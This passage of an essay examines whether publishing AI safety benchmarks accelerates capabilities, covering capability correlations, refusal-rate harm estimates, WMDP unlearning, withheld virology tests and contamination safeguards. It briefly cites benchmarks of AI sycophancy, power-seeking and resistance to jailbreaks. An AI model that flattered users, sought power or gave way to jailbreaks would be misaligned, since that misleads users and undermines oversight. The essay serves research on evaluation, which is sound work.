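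The maths scores average 40 with a standard deviation of 14.1, so model D's 50 becomes 0.71. The reading scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 7.1, so its 70 becomes 1.41. With only two tests that tend to rise together, the first principal component always gives them equal weights of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Model D's capability score is therefore

0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 1.41 ≈ 1.5

With more tests, the weights usually differ, and tests that rise and fall with most of the others get more weight.

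The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then, when there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The capability and truthfulness rankings differ only in the order of B and C. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A company could raise its truthfulness score just by training a more capable model, but that wouldn't raise its score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.

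Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models on 12 ability tests. The first principal component captured 70.8% of the variation in the scores, so a single number describes the models' abilities fairly well. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety test with a similar correlation to ability is hard to tell apart from another ability test. They called any correlation below 40% low.

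| Safety test | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | conversations, scored to match human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | difficult science questions, also used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
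| Discrim-Eval | unequal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge related to biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that about half of the safety tests it examined were closely correlated with capability. A test's name was a poor guide to whether it was one of them. More capable models were better at recognising moral norms but worse at behaving well in MACHIAVELLI's games. Two measures of calibration also differed sharply. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it also rewards a model for being right more often, while a measure that isolates calibration had a correlation of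 only 20.1%.

The smaller figures are imprecise. Two unrelated rankings of 26 models would typically show a correlation of about 20%, positive or negative, by chance. Many of the models came from the same families, so the effective sample is smaller still. Chance could easily explain the result for CrowS-Pairs, but not the results for QuALITY and WMDP.

### What the correlation misses

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's post about the paper, raised a good objection. Newer models are more capable and have usually had more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. Someone could also lower a safety test's correlation with capability by choosing models that had received extra safety training. If companies began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation would change even though its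 questions hadn't. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models, but defended them as a practical starting point.

The bigger problem for someone deciding whether to publish a test is that the method compares finished models, so it can't show what would happen if a developer trained on the test. MACHIAVELLI correlates negatively with capability, but it is also a large set of games with goals and scores, so a developer could ignore the measures of harm and train an agent to win.

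The method also gives odd results for dangerous-capability evaluations. On MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning skill, more capable models win more medals. If a researcher applied the method to MLE-bench, treated that skill as a danger and reversed the score, the test would have a strong negative correlation with capability and look safe from safetywashing. The correlation would be strongly positive if the researcher treated the skill as useful, even though developers could use the tasks in the same ways in both cases.

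A test meant to give warning can be closely linked with capability without being flawed. From the WMDP result, officials can infer that the next, more capable model will probably know more about weapons unless its developer acts to prevent this. The *Bitter Lesson* post recognises this, limiting its analysis to "hill-climbing" tests, on which researchers try to improve, and excluding "diagnostic" tests, which check whether a model has reached some threshold. But developers can turn a diagnostic test into a hill-climbing one without asking its creators. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified as a diagnostic test, and within months companies were competing on it.

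Ren and colleagues doubt that instructions accompanying a test can prevent this. BBQ, a test of bias, includes questions with clear answers as a contrast to its ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety measure. Ren and colleagues therefore want researchers to design tests on which more capable models don't automatically score higher, and to publish every new safety test's correlation with capability.

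### Does a better score mean less harm?

The sheet and the correlation mostly address the downsides of safety work. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) question its benefits. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that people already knew about and could describe in advance. In 79%, the main result was a simple rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refused. 68% used single exchanges, although many real conversations are longer.

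A refusal rate says little about harm unless one also knows how often people make the request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real chats. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05% of chats in one large collection. It refused 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93%. The rates of answered requests are

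0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00001, or one in about 90,000

0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.009, or one in about 110

The second is about 800 times the first, though the refusal rates look fairly close. (The paper prints 0.0012 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The calculation leaves out severity, and an answer about self-harm could do far more damage. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for them.

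If a test is a poor measure of real harm, publishing it is harder to justify, even if it speeds up AI only slightly. But some of the ten improvements that Yu and colleagues recommend would also make a test more useful to developers. They recommend more open-ended searches for failures, and exact records of prompts, model versions and scoring rules. They also criticise the reliance on single exchanges, but a test with long, realistic interactions and a carefully documented grader is close to a training environment. They warn about contamination, but none of their ten recommendations is to check whether a test could make AI more capable.

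### Anthropic's policy on capabilities research

Anthropic said in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally didn't publish research aimed at making models better at any sort of task, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It gave more efficient language models and better reinforcement learning algorithms as examples. It also said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and waited to release it publicly until the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

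The policy allows two other kinds of research. "Alignment science" studies whether models are really safe and whether safety methods work. "Alignment capabilities" covers new ways of making models helpful, honest and harmless, including RLHF and Constitutional AI. Anthropic acknowledged that these techniques are often economically valuable, but argued that RLHF was real safety research because later safety methods depended on it. It also hoped companies would invest more in alignment if they saw that alignment work made their models more valuable.

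Anthropic's policy classifies research by its aim, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika would classify it by its effect. Anthropic could publish the HH-RLHF dataset under its policy, for example, even though its own researchers had found that RLHF improved larger models on general tests.

Keeping a training method secret stops rivals from copying it to train models or build better graders. Anthropic can still use the method, and its products can still attract investors and show competitors what is possible. Outsiders have little evidence of how much the policy slows AI progress, because they can't see what Anthropic has held back or how soon others found the same ideas. Secrecy also protects a company's commercial lead, so a lab with no interest in safety might keep its methods secret too.

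### Filtering dangerous questions: WMDP

The first worry with tests about weapons is that the questions could teach someone something dangerous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public set of roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions cost over $200,000 to develop. At the time, labs kept most such tests private, so outside researchers had no common way to work on making models less dangerous.

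The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material but not the worst of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality, and the team removed any that experts flagged as sensitive. Two further experts judged whether each biology and chemistry question was sensitive. Lawyers then reviewed the whole set under US export-control rules.

In this process, the team removed 122 sensitive biology questions and kept them as a private test. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, which suggests that the public set is a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous knowledge. But with 122 questions, the typical error in a score of 65% is about four points, so the comparison could miss small differences. It also can't show whether the public questions have helped anyone do harm.

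Unusually, the team *wanted* developers to use WMDP as a target, by lowering their models' scores. The paper introduces a method of "unlearning", which removes knowledge from a trained model. It adjusts the model to reduce a combined loss, a number that is smaller when the model is closer to what the developer wants:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The first term is small when the model processes dangerous text as a novice would. The second is small when the model processes ordinary text as it did before. α sets the balance between the two terms. The researchers trained the model on related papers and code rather than on the WMDP questions, so a lower score wouldn't just mean the model had learned to fail those questions.

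| Model | Biology questions, before and after | Cyber questions, before and after | General knowledge, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The models lost little general knowledge overall, but Zephyr-7B lost much of its basic knowledge of virology and computer security, which doctors and defenders need.

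Competition for the best WMDP result would therefore push developers in a useful direction. Filtering the questions limits the harm if someone trains a model to score *higher*, but anyone can still use the remaining questions as training data, a reward signal or a way to find a model's weaknesses. However, a few thousand multiple-choice questions about weapons would do little for a model's general ability, so speeding up AI is a minor concern here.

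### Withholding questions: the Virology Capabilities Test

According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, measures a more practical skill, troubleshooting complex laboratory work. The questions often include images and require knowledge that people usually learn by working in a lab. SecureBio tried to write questions whose answers aren't online. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

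A model that can do this well could help a terrorist or a drug company. Developers have a commercial reason to train this skill, which they don't have for most weapons knowledge, so SecureBio has to worry about both misuse and contamination.

SecureBio keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on its other tasks. It also adds canary strings and looks for tasks that have leaked. As with FrontierMath, comparing scores can reveal memorised answers but not training on similar problems, which would raise both scores. A rise in both might reflect a real gain in ability, which the test is meant to detect.

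SecureBio also limits what goes into the questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 version of the test with 279 questions and no explicitly hazardous material. Reflection used it on Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. A leak of this version would expose less information that could cause harm, but the test may miss some questions that the most dangerous users would ask.

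Companies can still compete on public scores when a benchmark's questions are private. SecureBio publishes a dashboard of scores for models from nine companies and reports that the best models have overtaken human experts. Its speaker in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* said that many biology tests were "pretty much saturated". Keeping questions secret can slow contamination, but a test still becomes easier for models as their abilities improve.

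Developers can also learn from private tests before a release. In one report, SecureBio compares a model called "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2" with its competitors on several biology tests, so the developer could see where an unfinished model was weak. On two of the tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions, so SecureBio had to correct for refusals to estimate what the models knew.

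### Canary strings, passwords, held-out sets and agreements

Most other safeguards are designed to keep test scores meaningful. They slow AI development only where a developer would have benefited from the protected tasks.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string | accidental training on copies of the test | deliberate training, and training on copies that have lost the marker |
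| Password on the files | automatic collection by web crawlers | any use by a person who has the password |
| Held-out set | training on those tasks, as data or for reward | competing on published scores, training on similar tasks, and attracting investment |
| Access by agreement | whatever uses the agreement forbids | uses it allows, and breaches that nobody notices |

The evidence that canary strings keep tests out of training data is weak. They work only if developers filter out the files that contain them, and they couldn't have protected SWE-bench Verified, whose answers were already public. Password protection depends less on developers' cooperation, because a crawler can't read a locked file, but it fails if one user posts an unlocked copy. The effectiveness of either method is hard to measure, since a test may not have leaked only because few people wanted it.

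There is better evidence for held-out sets, mostly as a way to detect problems. They gave evidence against heavy memorisation on FrontierMath, but the result on SWE-bench Pro was harder to interpret because the private code may have been more difficult. The result is clear only if the held-out tasks are otherwise like the public ones, so it is safest to choose the held-out tasks at random before anyone has seen them.

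OpenAI's verbal promise about FrontierMath covered only training, but agreements can cover more. For example, a contract could forbid a lab from running a test on unfinished models, which would limit the test's use for choosing between designs. An evaluator can also run the test itself and return only a score, so the developer never gets the tasks.

A team can also share the full test with governments, evaluators and a few labs, and publish a small random sample with the models' attempts. Outsiders can then judge the quality of the questions without getting enough of them to train on. They could still copy the format and generate more, as Meta's researchers did with MLE-bench.

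### Publishing tests as deliberate targets

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, accepts that labs will train towards good tests and wants to use this. In a blog post, it says that about half of the tests in major model releases measure general skills and the other half dangerous ones. It wants more tests of skills that would help protect people: AI safety research, defending computer networks, preparing for pandemics and checking facts.

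BlueDot says openly that a well-designed test is most of the work of building a training environment, and it suggests selling the results to labs. Two people working full-time might produce a first batch in a month, and an interested lab might then pay for around 100 problems.

To find useful tasks, BlueDot suggests having a model repeat a finished safety project and noting where it gets stuck. A team could also ask safety researchers to log every time an AI tool fails them over a couple of weeks. For a longer process such as vaccine development, the team would list all the steps, find the worst bottleneck and write a measurable task for it.

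BlueDot warns against "general capabilities dressed up in safety language". It considers better Python programming a general capability, but thinks teaching models to use TransformerLens, a tool for studying how language models work inside, would remove an obstacle specific to safety research.

That distinction is hard to maintain. Using TransformerLens involves writing Python and understanding neural networks, and a model that practises both might get better at building AI as well as studying it. The researchers' complaints that BlueDot itself cites include made-up citations and models that take ten exchanges to understand a codebase. Most people who use AI for research or programming would like those problems fixed, and labs are already working on them.

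Before publishing its tasks, a team could train a small open model on some of them and measure how much it improves on other safety tasks, on ordinary programming and on a test of AI research such as MLE-bench. The tasks would be a good target if the model got much better at finding faults in other models but hardly any better at programming or AI research. If all three scores rose together, the team would have built a capabilities environment. This test follows Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to measure both safety and capabilities, and it is more relevant to a release than a correlation between finished models. It wouldn't be conclusive, because a larger model might transfer the skill more easily.

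BlueDot's approach makes the most sense for skills that labs would otherwise neglect. Coefficient Giving made a similar argument for rewarding subtle kinds of honesty. The approach is harder to justify for network defence, because companies already pay for it and the same skill can help attackers.

### Rules that bind and rules that don't

Of the safeguards described here, only export-control law and contracts are legally binding, and a contract binds only those who sign it. The WMDP team had to comply with US rules on exporting sensitive technical information, whatever it thought about the benefits of publishing. Those rules concern what a document could reveal about weapons and other sensitive technology, and were not written to slow down AI research.

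The other measures are advice or promises. Researchers can leave out the risk sheet, the capability correlation and everything that Yu and colleagues recommend. METR can ask developers not to train on its tasks, and Anthropic can warn people not to misuse its red-team data, but these requests do little to restrain someone who has downloaded the files without agreeing to any terms. Anthropic's policy on capabilities research is voluntary, and the word "generally" in it allows exceptions.

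The strictest checks therefore apply to tests about weapons, which developers have the least reason to train on. A researcher who builds an environment for training models to do AI research can usually put it online the same day, unless an employer or funder has a rule against it.
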